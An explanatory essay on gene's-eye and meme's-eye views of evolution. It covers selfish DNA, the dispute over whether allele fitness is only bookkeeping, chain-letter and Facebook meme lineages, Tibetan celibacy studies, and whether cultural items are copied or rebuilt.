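Both papers tried to explain why the amount of DNA in a species has little to do with how complex the organism seems, and why much of it does not code for proteins. Biologists had usually looked for some benefit to the organism. Orgel and Crick, and Doolittle and Sapienza, argued that no benefit was necessary, because a sequence that promotes its own copying will accumulate unless it does too much harm. This argument was controversial at the time. Presgraves and colleagues report that transposable elements are now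 known to be the largest single part of many genomes, and that most are parasitic, though organisms have come to depend on some of them.

Under this argument, a useless stretch of DNA is selfish only if it does something to increase its own copying. Otherwise it is a passive replicator. It may also be wrong to call a particular element useless, since an insertion occasionally changes a nearby gene in a way that benefits the organism.

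Sexual reproduction gives these elements much of their opportunity to spread. In a species that reproduces without sex, a harmful element stays in the line of descendants where it arose, and it declines if that line leaves fewer young than its rivals. Mating brings the element into new lines, so it can keep spreading even though it harms each one. A gene can gain while its carrier loses only if the gene can multiply other than by helping the carrier to reproduce, whether in the carrier's relatives, in its sperm and eggs, or in its genome.

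### The objection that gene payoffs are bookkeeping

Most genes do not drive or jump around the genome. In *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist Richard Lewontin argued that the fitness values biologists assign to ordinary genes are often only bookkeeping. Biologists can always calculate an allele's average fitness from the fitnesses of the organisms that carry it, but that does not show that the average describes a cause.

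Their main example was a gene for which having two different alleles is best, as with sickle-cell disease. In places with malaria, one copy of the sickle-cell allele, S, protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. People with two copies of the ordinary allele, A, have neither the disease nor the protection. Let the chances of surviving to have children be 0.8 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

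If A makes up a share *p* of the alleles and people mate at random, an A allele has another A as its partner with probability *p*, and an S with probability 1 − *p*. The average fitnesses are:

- A: 0.8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.2*p*
- S: 1*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.8*p*

These are equal, at 0.84, when *p* = 0.8. A does better than S and spreads when it is less common than this, and does worse and declines when it is more common, so the shares stop changing when A reaches 80 per cent.

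| Genotype | Chance of survival | Share at birth | Share among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.8 | 64% | 61% |
| AS | 1 | 32% | 38% |
| SS | 0.2 | 4% | 1% |

Selection takes place in every generation, although the alleles' averages of 0.84 don't show it. Of each generation, 16 per cent die before they can have children, and people with SS are far more likely to do so than people with AS. The survivors' genotypes are therefore in different proportions from those at birth, and random mating then restores the original proportions.

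Sober and Lewontin also argued that S has no consistent effect for selection to act on. Replacing an A with an S raises survival from 0.8 to 1 if the other allele is A, but lowers it from 1 to 0.2 if the other allele is S. They concluded that the combinations of alleles cause survival, and that S's average survival is a mathematical artefact of those combinations.

The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher replied in *The Return of the Gene* (1988) that an allele's partner is part of its environment. Many traits help in one environment and harm in another, and biologists average over environments without treating the result as an artefact. Dark wings help a moth in sooty woods on average, even though a dark moth will sometimes land on a pale patch of bark.

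Their approach can recover the selection that is lost in the single average. At equilibrium, 80 per cent of alleles have A as a partner, and among these S has an advantage of 0.2. The other 20 per cent have S as a partner, and among these A has an advantage of 0.8. Multiplying each share by its advantage gives 0.16 in both cases, so the two opposing kinds of selection balance exactly. An account in terms of alleles can therefore include everything in the table, as long as it records each allele's partner as well as the average.

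This answers the objection that a gene's-eye account must lose information. It leaves open whether the partner is really "environment" or half of a single cause. Counting alleles cannot settle that question, because both descriptions predict the same numbers. Sterelny and Kitcher accepted that the same selection can have more than one adequate description.

The bookkeeping objection is much weaker against drivers. In the example with *k* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3, the carriers' fitness is 0.7, and anyone who knew only that would predict that the driver would disappear. To predict that it spreads, one must also know how often it gets into the sperm, which depends on the gene's own effects on its rival.

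### The gene as a formal agent

Dawkins required a translation for any talk of a gene's aims, and Gardner and Welch set out to provide one for genes in general. They modelled how selection changes a population, separately modelled an agent trying to maximise something, and proved that statements about one model correspond to statements about the other.

The model of selection starts with positions in the genomes of a population, each occupied by a piece of DNA. A gene's fitness, *w*, is the number of positions in the next generation that receive their DNA from it. The model therefore covers drivers and transposable elements as well as ordinary genes. Each gene also has a number *g*, which can be 1 for the allele of interest and 0 for all others, so that the average of *g* is the allele's share. An equation published by George Price in 1970 then divides the change in that average into two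 parts:

change in average *g* = cov(*w*, *g*) + E(*w*Δ*g*)

The first part, the covariance of fitness with *g*, is the effect of selection. If an allele fills 1 per cent of positions and leaves 1.26 copies when the average gene leaves 1, the covariance is 0.01 × 1.26 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.0026, and the allele's share rises to 1.26 per cent. The second part is the effect of differences between a gene and its copies, such as those caused by mutation. Gardner and Welch link only selection to the idea of an agent, after averaging out the effects of chance.

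The model of the agent has a set of possible strategies and a score for each one. The agent is a gene, its strategies are the effects it could have, and the score is its expected fitness. An optimal strategy is one that no other strategy in the set can beat. Among the results are these:

- If every gene has an optimal strategy, selection does not change the share of any allele, and no new allele from the permitted set can spread by selection.
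- If all the genes do equally badly, selection has nothing to act on for the moment, but a better allele would spread if it appeared.
- If some genes do better than others, each allele's share changes by the covariance of *g* with the genes' relative scores.

This specifies what genes would have to maximise for selection to stop changing the population, but it doesn't imply that they reach the optimum.

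Genes also affect one another's fitness, so the score has to be inclusive fitness, which adds a gene's effect on its own copying to its effects on the copying of other genes, each multiplied by relatedness. If an effect reduces a gene's own copies by 0.2 and increases a related gene's by 0.6, with a relatedness of 1/2, the score rises by (1/2 × 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.1. Selection favours the effect even though the gene that has it leaves fewer copies.

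Gardner and Welch conclude that genes can be altruistic and that the theory of the selfish gene is misnamed, but this depends on what one means by a gene. They treat a single piece of DNA as the agent, whereas Dawkins, when he was most explicit, meant all the copies of an allele together. In the example, one piece of DNA loses but the allele gains, so the allele is still selfish by Dawkins's definition. Gardner and Welch object that an allele cannot be an agent because it comes with a particular effect, which makes it a strategy. One can imagine a piece of DNA "choosing" which protein to code for, but an allele has no alternatives to choose from. This is a good objection to treating the allele as a maximiser, but it doesn't affect the simpler claim that alleles gain and lose copies.

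Their theory also bears on the bookkeeping dispute, because it counts only the average, additive part of each gene's effects and leaves out effects that depend on particular combinations. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, both alleles have the same score, so both count as optimal if there are no others, even though 16 per cent of the population die young. The theory describes how selection affects the shares of alleles, but one still needs the genotypes to account for the deaths. Gardner and Welch accept that ignoring combinations can give a quite inaccurate account of evolution as a whole.

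A more serious limit is that an agent must have sole control of its strategy, and no single gene controls the form of an eye. Treating the organism as the agent gives a much simpler account of why the eye's parts work together than dividing the eye into a great many small effects, each with its own gene. Gardner and Welch expect to find most adaptations of single genes close to the DNA, for example in proteins.

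In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha argued that it makes sense to treat an evolved thing as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits have evolved to serve one overall goal. Fair inheritance gives an organism much of that unity, because its genes then mostly gain from the same outcomes. A male fly with both *SD* and a suppressor has less of it, because one part of its genome kills sperm that another part saves.

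In *The Gene's-Eye View of Evolution* (2021), the biologist J. Arvid Ågren distinguished using the gene's-eye view to explain adaptation in general from using it to explain selfish genetic elements. The case for the second use is much stronger. Biologists can usually explain an eye without treating any gene as an agent, because the eye serves its owner. The poison in a mouse's sperm does nothing for the mouse, so they have to explain it by how it increases the number of copies of *t*.

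## What it means to call a meme selfish

In chapter 11 of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins defined a meme as a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase, a clothing fashion or a way of making pots. Most genes can reach new carriers only through reproduction, but memes can also pass between unrelated people. Dawkins's main claim was that a cultural trait may have become common simply because it is good at spreading. Biologists had tended to explain culture by looking for some benefit to people's survival or their genes. Dawkins agreed that genes had produced brains capable of imitation, but he thought that what those brains imitated need not help the genes.

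### What memes compete for

Dawkins admitted that memes have no obvious equivalent of chromosomes or alleles, so what they compete for is less clear than it is for genes. He suggested that they compete mainly for people's time and attention, and also for broadcasting time, newspaper columns and library shelves. This rivalry is looser than the one between genes, because a song that someone hums all day takes a little attention from everything else and may not displace any particular song.

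Dawkins then applied the three properties of a successful replicator to memes. The longevity of a single copy matters little, as it does for genes, although written records may explain why Jewish religious law has lasted for thousands of years. Fecundity matters more, and one could estimate it for a tune by counting the people who whistle it, or for a scientific idea by counting citations. He wrote that he was "on shaky ground" with copying-fidelity, since people usually change an idea when they retell it. He proposed that the meme of Darwin's theory is whatever all the people who understand the theory have in common. This helps, but it makes the copying accurate partly by definition, because anything people change no longer counts as part of the meme.

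Dawkins was more cautious in *The Extended Phenotype*. He wrote that memes may blend with one another and that their mutations, unlike those of genes, may be directed towards a goal. He thought the comparison might be more useful for clarifying natural selection than for explaining human culture, and said he did not know enough about the research on culture to contribute to it with authority.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that the human mind is largely the product of memes that have reorganised the brain. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) he added that how well a meme spreads has no necessary connection with whether it is good for people.

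The psychologist Susan Blackmore (1997) hoped that memes would explain why people talk so much, are so nice to each other and have such big brains. In her 1999 book *The Meme Machine*, she proposed that once people had begun to imitate, those who chose well what to imitate left more children, so the spread of memes drove the growth of the brain. She also thought that kindness could spread because people like and copy those who are kind. The meme would then be selfish and its carrier altruistic, as with the allele for maternal care. In *The Power of the Meme Meme*, Blackmore concludes more generally that memes can evolve without regard to their effects on genes, and her encyclopedia entry *Gene and Meme* (2024) still treats them as a second replicator. Her account of the brain is much harder to test than Dawkins's original claim, because nobody can find out who imitated whom in the distant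 past.

### A meme's payoff

A meme's payoff is the number of new carriers that each carrier produces in a generation, counting both the carrier's own children who take up the meme and anyone else who takes it up from the carrier. If both parents carry the meme, a child who takes it up counts as half a new carrier for each parent. If couples who share a belief have three children each and 80 per cent of the children keep it, the payoff from children is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If each believer also persuades 0.1 other people on average, the total is 1.3.

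Dawkins's example of a conflict between memes and genes was celibacy. A celibate priest has no children, but Dawkins suggested that he may have more time to influence other people than a priest with a family. Suppose that each celibate persuades an average of 1.3 people to become celibate. After ten generations, 100 celibates become about 1,380. An allele that made all its carriers celibate would not be passed to children, and would disappear in one generation unless the carriers helped relatives who also carried it.

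The growth cannot continue indefinitely, because celibate people have no children and must recruit other people's. If the number of converts falls in proportion to the share of people who are not yet celibate, growth stops when the celibate share, *p*, reaches about 23 per cent, where 1.3 × (1 − *p*) = 1.

A payoff of 1.3 doesn't show that celibacy itself helps the meme. Dawkins suggested that religious memes reinforce one another, so celibacy might spread only because it belongs to a successful religion. The relevant comparison is with married priests of the same religion. If each of them wins, on average, one convert and has 0.4 children who become priests, married priesthood has a payoff of 1.4 and will spread faster. Celibacy has an advantage only if the time it frees brings in more converts than the number of children who would have become priests.

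### The family tree of a chain letter

A meme's copies are easiest to count when the meme is a text that people reproduce in full. In the early 1980s the writer Douglas Hofstadter discussed self-copying sentences in his magazine column, and readers sent him more. The simplest was "Copy me!" Chain letters add reasons to obey, usually a promise of good luck for sending copies and a warning of bad luck for failing to.

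In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) worked out the family tree of 33 versions of one such letter, collected between 1980 and 1995. The versions averaged about 2,000 characters and had 15 different titles. Nearly all were faded photocopies of typed pages. Bennett and colleagues inferred that people photocopied a letter until it was almost illegible, then someone retyped it, introducing new errors.

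They measured how closely two letters were related with a computer program that compresses files by removing repetition. If two letters share a lot of text, compressing them together saves much more space than compressing them separately. They built a tree from the savings for every pair, and letters that shared a distinctive change nearly always sat together on it. In one branch, for example, a general who "lost his life" had become a man who "lost his wife", and "before his death" had become "before her death". One letter combined features of two separate branches, so its writer apparently had two versions at hand.

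The parts the letter needed in order to spread did not change. The misfortunes of people who broke the chain varied more, and unfamiliar names varied most, since a typist is unlikely to notice an error in one. The letters therefore formed lineages and inherited differences, meeting the first two of the four requirements for selfishness.

The mathematician Daniel VanArsdale (1998) has collected over 900 dated chain letters, and his archive shows one version replacing the others. In 1979 a letter appeared with a postscript that asked readers not to ignore it and said that it worked. Three of the seven luck letters in the archive from 1978 and 1979 end this way. So do all eight from the next two years and all 152 from 1982 to 2005, except for a few that had apparently lost part of the postscript.

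A small advantage is enough for such a takeover. Suppose a letter asks for 20 copies and 5 per cent of recipients comply. Every 100 letters then lead to 100 more, so the number in circulation stays constant. If a new ending raises compliance to 6 per cent, every 100 letters lead to 120. With one round of copying a week, the number of letters with the new ending doubles in less than four weeks, and VanArsdale calculated that 20 copies could become 26 million in eighteen months. He noted that real growth would slow sooner, because people who have already received such a letter are less likely to comply.

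VanArsdale could not tell whether the postscript caused the takeover. The same letter also contained a new condition, that the reader would have good luck only after sending the letter on, and its descendants inherited both changes. The postscript may have been a passive replicator that spread because it was attached to a more effective sentence.

### Copied messages on Facebook

Facebook later provided far more data. Before it introduced a "Share" button, users had to copy and paste a friend's message into their own post to pass it on, and many messages included a request to do so. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) traced 4,087 of these memes, with more than 460 million copies in total. It counted a post as a copy if a friend had already posted the same wording, and as a mutation if the wording was new among the user's friends.

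One of the memes began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers to post it for the rest of the day if they agreed. About 11 per cent of its copies contained a change. At that rate, the exact wording would survive ten successive copies only about 31 per cent of the time. Even so, users posted one early version more than 470,000 times. Some changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", and later copies of their versions kept the change.

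By Eigen's reasoning, if 11 per cent of the copies of a message contain errors, the original wording will still persist as long as people copy it at least 1.12 times (1/0.89) as often as the altered versions.

But most changes made no difference to how often people copied a message. Adamic and colleagues compared the popularity of different wordings with a model in which every existing copy is equally likely to produce the next one, and the model fitted most memes well. In this model, some wordings still become far more common than others, mainly because they appeared early or were lucky. Most variants therefore met the first two requirements for selfishness but not the third, that differences between variants affect the number of copies.

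Some phrases seemed to help memes get copied. Within the same meme, versions with "paste if you agree" averaged 2.8 times as many copies as versions without it. Versions with the pattern "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who … will" averaged 11 copies, compared with 7 for all versions. The versions may also have differed in other ways, so these comparisons do not prove that the phrases were responsible.

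A variant's success also depended on its audience. Adamic and colleagues scored users' politics from −2 for very liberal to 2 for very conservative. People who posted the health-care version averaged −0.87, while those who posted a version blaming government involvement in health care averaged 0.88. The reworded version spread among people who would probably not have copied the original.

An important limitation of the data is that Adamic and colleagues found the messages by searching for words such as "copy", "paste" and "repost", so nearly all contained instructions for their own copying. Most ideas carry no such instructions, and people seldom pass them on word for word.

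### Newer counts of copies

*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that the "Share" button has since made copying and pasting largely unnecessary. Sharing copies a post with perfect fidelity, so it supplies no new variants. People still choose to alter some messages. *Unmasking information manipulation* (2023) counted 9,381 exact copies, 1,047 rewordings and 7,887 translations among duplicated social media messages. Some of these messages came from organised campaigns, which may copy more exactly than ordinary users do.

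How often a meme is copied can also depend on something other than its content. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), people chose images and then altered them. When they could see how popular each image was, they made smaller changes, and the images became less diverse. They also tended to choose images that were already popular, which mostly replaced random choice rather than choice based on the images themselves. An image that gains copies because it already has many is closer to a passive replicator than to a selfish one.

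Some memes, such as conspiracy theories, may last longer because people change them. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) measures changes in the theories' meaning, psychological tone and the people and actions they describe. Many theories reappear in altered form after repeated debunking. However, the more a theory changes, the harder it is to tell whether the new version is a copy of the old one or a different idea.

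### Whether memes exploit their carriers

Dawkins quoted with approval the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's remark that someone who plants a fertile meme in another person's mind literally parasitises that person's brain. Dennett qualified this in *Breaking the Spell* (2006). Biologists divide organisms that live in or on others into those that help, harm or make no difference to their hosts, and he thought memes could be of all three kinds. The idea of boiling dirty water helps its carriers, and may spread because their neighbours see the benefit. A tune in someone's head usually makes little difference. A belief that leads sick people to refuse an effective treatment harms them.

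To show that a meme harms its carriers, researchers must compare them with similar people who do not carry it. A simple survey can make belief in a miracle cure look harmful because people who are already ill are more likely to adopt it. The best evidence would come from introducing the meme to randomly chosen people and following them and an unexposed group, though this would often be unethical. Researchers would also have to decide whether harm means fewer offspring or a loss of happiness, health or income.

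Even a harmful meme does not necessarily exploit its carriers, since it might spread in spite of the harm. Exploitation requires that the feature that harms carriers also increases the number of copies. Some invented figures for chain letters show the difference:

| Version of the letter | Copies each sender makes | Recipients who comply | New senders per sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for 5 copies | 5 | 15% | 0.75 |
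| Asks for 20 copies | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Asks for 20 copies and includes a death threat | 20 | 6% | 1.2 |

The letter with the threat spreads and the others do not, although it takes senders four times as much work as the first version and frightens them. It may also frighten the 94 per cent of recipients who ignore it. VanArsdale found something similar in his archive. Someone had removed the story of an unbeliever's death, and letters without it soon disappeared. He suspected that the missing threat had reduced circulation, but only a handful of these letters survive.

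People who send chain letters may get something in return. Around 1990 a chain letter circulated among celebrities and executives, who attached humorous notes on their own headed paper. VanArsdale concluded that they mainly wanted to show off their connections, so sending five copies was probably worth the trouble to them.

Celibacy is a better test, because it greatly reduces the number of offspring a person has. Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (*Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, 2022) surveyed 530 Tibetan households in western China, where some families used to send a son to a Buddhist monastery. Men with a monk for a brother had 75 per cent more children than men whose brothers were not monks, and about as many as only sons. Men with a monk for a son had 15 per cent more grandchildren than other fathers. Micheletti and colleagues think that a monk leaves more of the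 family's wealth to his brothers, who can then marry and have children earlier. In their mathematical model, selection can favour making a minority of sons celibate, but only if the parents decide.

The result for fathers is disputed. *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits* objects that the comparison included men with only one son, who would rarely send him to a monastery. Families were limited to three children, so these men probably had more daughters, and the critics believed that women in the sample had fewer children than men. The reply, *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, contradicts that belief with averages of 1.64 children for women and 1.53 for men. It also restricts a comparison to first-born men with exactly one younger brother. Those whose brother was a monk had 59 per cent more children, though this group contained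 only 134 men.

Figures in the reply also allow a rough check on who gains. Among men with brothers, excluding monks, first-borns averaged 1.08 children and younger brothers 0.45. If a younger brother gives up 0.45 children by becoming a monk and the elder gains 59 per cent, or about 0.64, their parents have more grandchildren. But brothers have a relatedness of 1/2, so by Hamilton's rule the elder's gain is worth only 0.32 to the monk, less than the 0.45 he gives up. This fits the model's conclusion that parents and sons can have opposite interests. The check is rough because some of the men were still in their teens and the survey could not show that the monks caused their brothers' success.

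Two later studies are consistent with a benefit to the family. *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* followed older Tibetans for seven years and found a lower risk of death among those with a monk in the household. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices across different world religions* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) compared 352 societies. It found that celibacy was more common in monogamous societies and probably also in those where children inherit land, which fits the idea that celibacy reduces competition between siblings. Many of the other effects were weak or uncertain.

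Whether celibacy exploits its carriers therefore depends partly on who carries the meme. If the meme is a monk's own commitment to celibacy, its carriers have no children and it can spread only by recruitment, as in Dawkins's example. If it is the practice of sending a younger son to the monastery, its carriers are the parents, who may gain grandchildren and can pass the practice on to their other sons. Micheletti and colleagues measured children and grandchildren but not how many people took up the practice from each monk or parent. Adamic and colleagues counted copies of messages but did not measure whether posting them benefited the people who did so. To show exploitation convincingly, a study would need both measurements for rival versions of the same meme, and would have to find that the version that left its carriers worse off also gained more carriers.

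## Whether ideas are copied or rebuilt

Chain letters and pasted messages are unusual memes because people reproduce them word for word. Someone who retells a story, or tries to make the lasagne they ate at a friend's house, produces something similar without copying every detail. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that a chain of causes can link very similar cultural items without any memetic inheritance.

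### Three conditions for replication

Sperber's essay sets three conditions for replication, which a blog post by a defender of memetics, *Daniel Dennett* (2013), quotes in full. For B to be a replica of A:

1. A must cause B, together with background conditions.
2. B must be similar to A in relevant respects.
3. The process that produces B must get the information that makes B similar to A from A.

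These conditions are close to Godfrey-Smith's definition of a replicate. The third is the hardest to meet. For example, one person's laugh can cause a similar laugh in someone else, but the second person already knew how to laugh and took only the cue to start from the first.

Sperber thought most culture fails the third condition in a similar way. Nobody can see an idea in another person's head, so a listener works it out from words and gestures, with the help of what they already know. Two people who share a lot of background knowledge may end up with very similar ideas, but much of the similarity then comes from that knowledge.

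The blogger replies that DNA copying has systematic distortions too, and that changes in transmission are a kind of mutation. This is a fair point, but it matters how often these changes happen. Gil-White (2008) points out that genetic adaptations can accumulate because mutations are rare and usually small. If most copies differed substantially from their originals, a version that was copied many times would have little influence on what people believed next.

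### The paper junk and the star

Dawkins thought that copying in culture could be more accurate than it looks. In TIME's *The Selfish Meme* (1999), he recalled that when he was about nine, his father taught him to fold a square of paper into a Chinese junk, with intermediate stages that resembled a catamaran, a cupboard with doors and a picture in a frame. He taught his friends, and the skill spread through his boarding school like measles.

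The essay is adapted from Dawkins's foreword to Blackmore's *The Meme Machine*, in which he also compared two imaginary chains of children. In one, each child copies the previous child's drawing of a junk, and the picture soon deteriorates. In the other, each child learns from the previous one how to fold a junk. Some of these chains break because a child forgets a step, but errors from careless folding do not accumulate. If one child folds a corner slightly short of the middle, the next child realises it was meant to reach the middle and folds it there. Dawkins concluded that the children who fold junks copy the instructions and not the flawed product.

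In 1893 Henry Balfour, the curator of the Pitt Rivers Museum in Oxford, gave someone a drawing of a snail on a twig and asked for an accurate copy. He gave that copy to the next person to copy, and so on. Laurel Waycott recounts that the snail ended up almost unrecognisable.

Sperber answered Dawkins with two imaginary chains of drawings, one starting with a meaningless scribble and the other with a five-pointed star. Small changes accumulate as the scribble is copied, until it no longer resembles the original. The star survives because each person recognises it and draws a star of their own, so a neat star can follow a clumsy one. Sperber thought the same was true of the origami junk. A child learning to fold it cannot copy unspoken instructions and has to infer them from the movements of someone's hands. On this view, the error correction that Dawkins relied on is evidence that the children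 are doing something other than copying.

The two chains also suggest a way to test whether people are copying or rebuilding. Errors accumulate when people copy, so neighbouring items are more alike than distant ones, but when people rebuild, the tenth star differs no more from the first than the second did. Bennett and colleagues could reconstruct a family tree of chain letters because each letter inherited the errors of the one before. Researchers have done the same for manuscripts of *The Canterbury Tales*.

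Sperber was right that each child supplies the neatness of the folds, but their order is passed down, because a child who has never seen a paper junk folded is very unlikely to hit on the right sequence. Dawkins's father learned it during a craze that the matron started at his school, and Dawkins brought it back to a new generation of boys there 25 years later.

### Cultural attraction

If people rebuild ideas, it is puzzling that traditions last. Sperber argues that they last because people tend to change them in the same direction. Successive versions therefore drift towards a particular form, called an attractor, in a process called cultural attraction. Researchers who identify an attractor still have to explain the drift by finding what biases the changes.

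The bias can come from memory. Stories about gods and ghosts often combine ordinary expectations about people with a few striking exceptions. A god may be jealous, as people are, but also immortal. Experiments have found that people remember such combinations well and pass them on. The bias can also come from outside the mind, since a kayak has to float regardless of what its builder has learned.

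Scott-Phillips (2017), in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*, carried out a thought experiment of Sperber's that contrasts copying with rebuilding. He concluded that people normally rebuild, and that the two processes call for different explanations of stability. One has to explain how people copy accurately if they copy, but why some forms are easier to reproduce than others if they rebuild.

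### Experiments with chains of learners

In a transmission-chain experiment, each participant learns from what the previous one produced. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) reviews several. In one, Xu and colleagues taught people invented words for shades of colour, starting each chain with random pairings of words and shades. Over 13 generations of learners, the words came to divide up the colours much as real languages do. The participants had apparently all made similar changes, presumably because they saw colours in similar ways.

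Eriksson and Coultas used stories to compare rebuilding with selection. In one experiment, people retold stories along a chain, and the disgusting parts survived better. In another, people could not alter a story but chose whether to read it and whether to pass it on, and the disgusting material again did better. Acerbi and Mesoudi observe that selection seemed to have the stronger effect. The less disgusting material had vanished by the end of the chains where people chose, but some of it remained where people retold. Because both processes favoured disgusting material, the experiments do not show which would have the greater effect if they worked in opposite directions.

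People sometimes copy even what they could work out for themselves. In an experiment by Flynn and Smith, adults watched someone get a reward out of a box by dragging bolts, tapping with a tool, lifting a door and inserting the tool. Only the last two actions were necessary. When the experimenter demonstrated, people tended to copy all four, even if the box was transparent and they could see that the first two did nothing. People left out the useless actions when another participant demonstrated with the transparent box. The same task can therefore lead to copying or rebuilding, depending on who demonstrates it and how much the learner can see.

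*Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission* (*PLoS One*, 2021) describes a more recent method, which separates the two processes within a single demonstration. The demonstrator's actions included signals that suited the situation but were not meant to be passed on. Someone who copies the movements should reproduce the signals, whereas someone who works out the purpose of the actions should drop them. The results showed that researchers can tell these predictions apart, but the study was a proof of concept and did not measure how common each process is outside the laboratory.

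### Selection among rebuilt ideas

Sperber inferred that if people rebuild ideas, selection between ideas has little effect. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002), the anthropologists Henrich and Boyd accepted his premises for the sake of argument and used three mathematical models to show that his conclusion does not follow from them.

In the first model, *x* represents a belief about the moon, from 0 (it is a conscious being with goals) to 1 (it is just a big rock). Values in between represent mixtures, such as the belief that the moon moves by physical law but changes colour with its mood.

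1. In each round, everyone observes one other person and infers that person's belief.
2. The inference is biased. If the other person's *x* is below 0.6, the learner ends up halfway between *x* and 0. If it is above 0.6, the learner ends up halfway between *x* and 1.
3. Learners are slightly more likely to choose people with a higher *x*, in proportion to 1 + 0.05*x*.

The mixtures soon disappear. A belief at 0.4 becomes 0.2 in the next learner, then 0.1, then 0.05, while a belief at 0.7 becomes 0.85 and then 0.925. Once nearly everyone is close to 0 or 1, the only lasting difference is which of the two they are near, and learners inherit that difference. The two beliefs then behave like a pair of alleles, even though each learner rebuilds them, and the share of rock believers follows the replicator equation. If it starts at 40 per cent, it reaches 90 per cent after a little over 50 rounds,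 although the bias in choosing whom to learn from is only a tenth as strong as the bias in inference.

In 2007 Nicolas Claidière and Sperber objected to two assumptions. The first was that selection favours a belief that is also an attractor. If people most admired a mixed theory of the moon, the population would still end up at whichever attractor was on the same side of the dividing line as that theory. The second was that nobody crosses the line. Suppose that 10 per cent of those who learn from a rock believer come away thinking the moon is conscious, and 2 per cent of those who learn from a believer in a conscious moon come away thinking it is a rock. Without selection, rock believers would settle at 17 per cent of the population. With the same selection as before, they settle at 23 per cent, so selection still has an effect but no longer determines the outcome alone.

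Henrich and Boyd's second model deals with plain error. There are two beliefs, A and B, and a learner who observes someone gets that person's belief wrong 20 per cent of the time. If everyone learns from one person, the share of people who hold A goes from *q* to 0.2 + 0.6*q* in the next round, and any majority quickly disappears. Suppose instead that each learner observes ten people and adopts the belief that seems more common, tossing a coin if there is a tie. If the whole population holds A, a learner acquires B only about 2 per cent of the time, because at least five of the ten inferences have to be wrong. The table shows what happens in a population where 80 per cent hold A at first.

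| | Learning from one person | Following the majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% |
| After 1 round | 68% | 87% |
| After 2 rounds | 61% | 93% |
| After 3 rounds | 56% | 96% |
| In the long run | 50% | 97% |

A population that starts with 20 per cent A would settle at about 3 per cent A if its members followed the majority. Two groups can therefore keep different traditions even though individuals often misunderstand one another.

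However, following the majority also holds back new ideas. A can spread from 3 per cent to nearly everyone if learners are twice as likely to observe a holder of A as a holder of B, but it stays at about 4 per cent if they are only one and a half times as likely. Henrich and Boyd accept that selection must be fairly strong to work under these conditions, but they argue that selection on culture often is.

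The third model has no exact copies at all. Everyone tries to learn a skill, such as making arrows, from the best person in the group. A typical learner falls short of the expert by an amount α, but results vary, and β measures how much. With *N* learners, the average skill changes in each round by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

If α is 5 and β is 1, a group of 200 gains about 0.9 each round and a group of 50 loses about 0.5. The larger group improves because it is more likely to include someone who, by luck or a useful mistake, does better than the expert, and everyone then learns from that person. Henrich used the same reasoning to argue that the Tasmanians lost some of their technology over the last 8,000 years because their population suddenly fell.

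In the first two models, one belief can gain carriers at another's expense, so it makes sense to ask which has the higher payoff. In the third, people get better at making arrows even though no particular technique multiplies. Like Godfrey-Smith's examples of evolution without replicators, this model shows that selection can improve a culture without selfish memes.

### How far the two sides disagree

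Acerbi and Mesoudi argue that much of the dispute comes from using "attraction" in two senses. The broad sense covers any change with a direction, including change that results from choosing between accurate copies, so it is just another name for cultural evolution. In the narrow sense, attraction means only that people alter what they pass on in similar ways, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had already modelled in 1985 as "guided variation". On the narrow reading, the two sides disagree about how much cultural change comes from alteration and how much from selection, and the answer may vary from one part of culture to another.

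Whether an idea is copied or rebuilt also depends on what counts as the item. People who retell *Cinderella* preserve the basic story well, in which a girl mistreated by her stepmother marries a prince, but they change the sentences nearly every time. This makes the dispute easier to settle case by case, but it also lets either side choose the description that suits it. The family-tree test is a useful check, because a description is informative only if differences at that level persist from one telling to the next.

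Acerbi and Mesoudi expect people to copy most accurately when they cannot work out the answer for themselves. For example, getting nine of the ten steps in a Windsor knot right does not produce a nearly correct knot, so a learner who guesses gets little help from the result. Writing, recipes and deliberate teaching also make copying more accurate.

Not everyone accepts the reconciliation. In 2024, Blackmore still maintained that people imitate accurately enough for memes to be selfish in the same sense as genes. Selection and alteration can also interact. In the 2026 experiment with images, people altered less when they could see what was popular. An estimate of accuracy from one setting may therefore not apply in another.

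### Which ideas have a payoff in copies

Measuring a meme's payoff requires knowing which new carriers got the relevant feature from an earlier carrier. In the first moon model with switching, rock believers stay at 23 per cent of the population, but each produces only about 0.93 new rock believers per round. The other new rock believers learned from people who thought the moon was conscious, but concluded for themselves that it was a rock. Looking only at the steady share would therefore overestimate the belief's payoff.

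The same mistake is easy to make with stories. Suppose that each telling of the usual *Cinderella* leads to one retelling on average, and each telling of a version with a kind stepmother leads to two, but nine in ten of those who retell the kind version make the stepmother wicked again. Each telling of the kind version then leads to only 0.2 more tellings of it and 1.8 of the wicked version, so the wicked version becomes more common partly because the kind one is retold so often.

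So whether an idea has a payoff depends on which of its features one is asking about:

| Item | Features learners take from the original | Features learners mostly supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chain letter or manuscript | wording | corrections of obvious errors |
| Paper junk or necktie knot | order of the steps | neatness |
| Folk tale | plot and some details | most of the wording |
| Invented colour words | the words | where one colour ends and the next begins |
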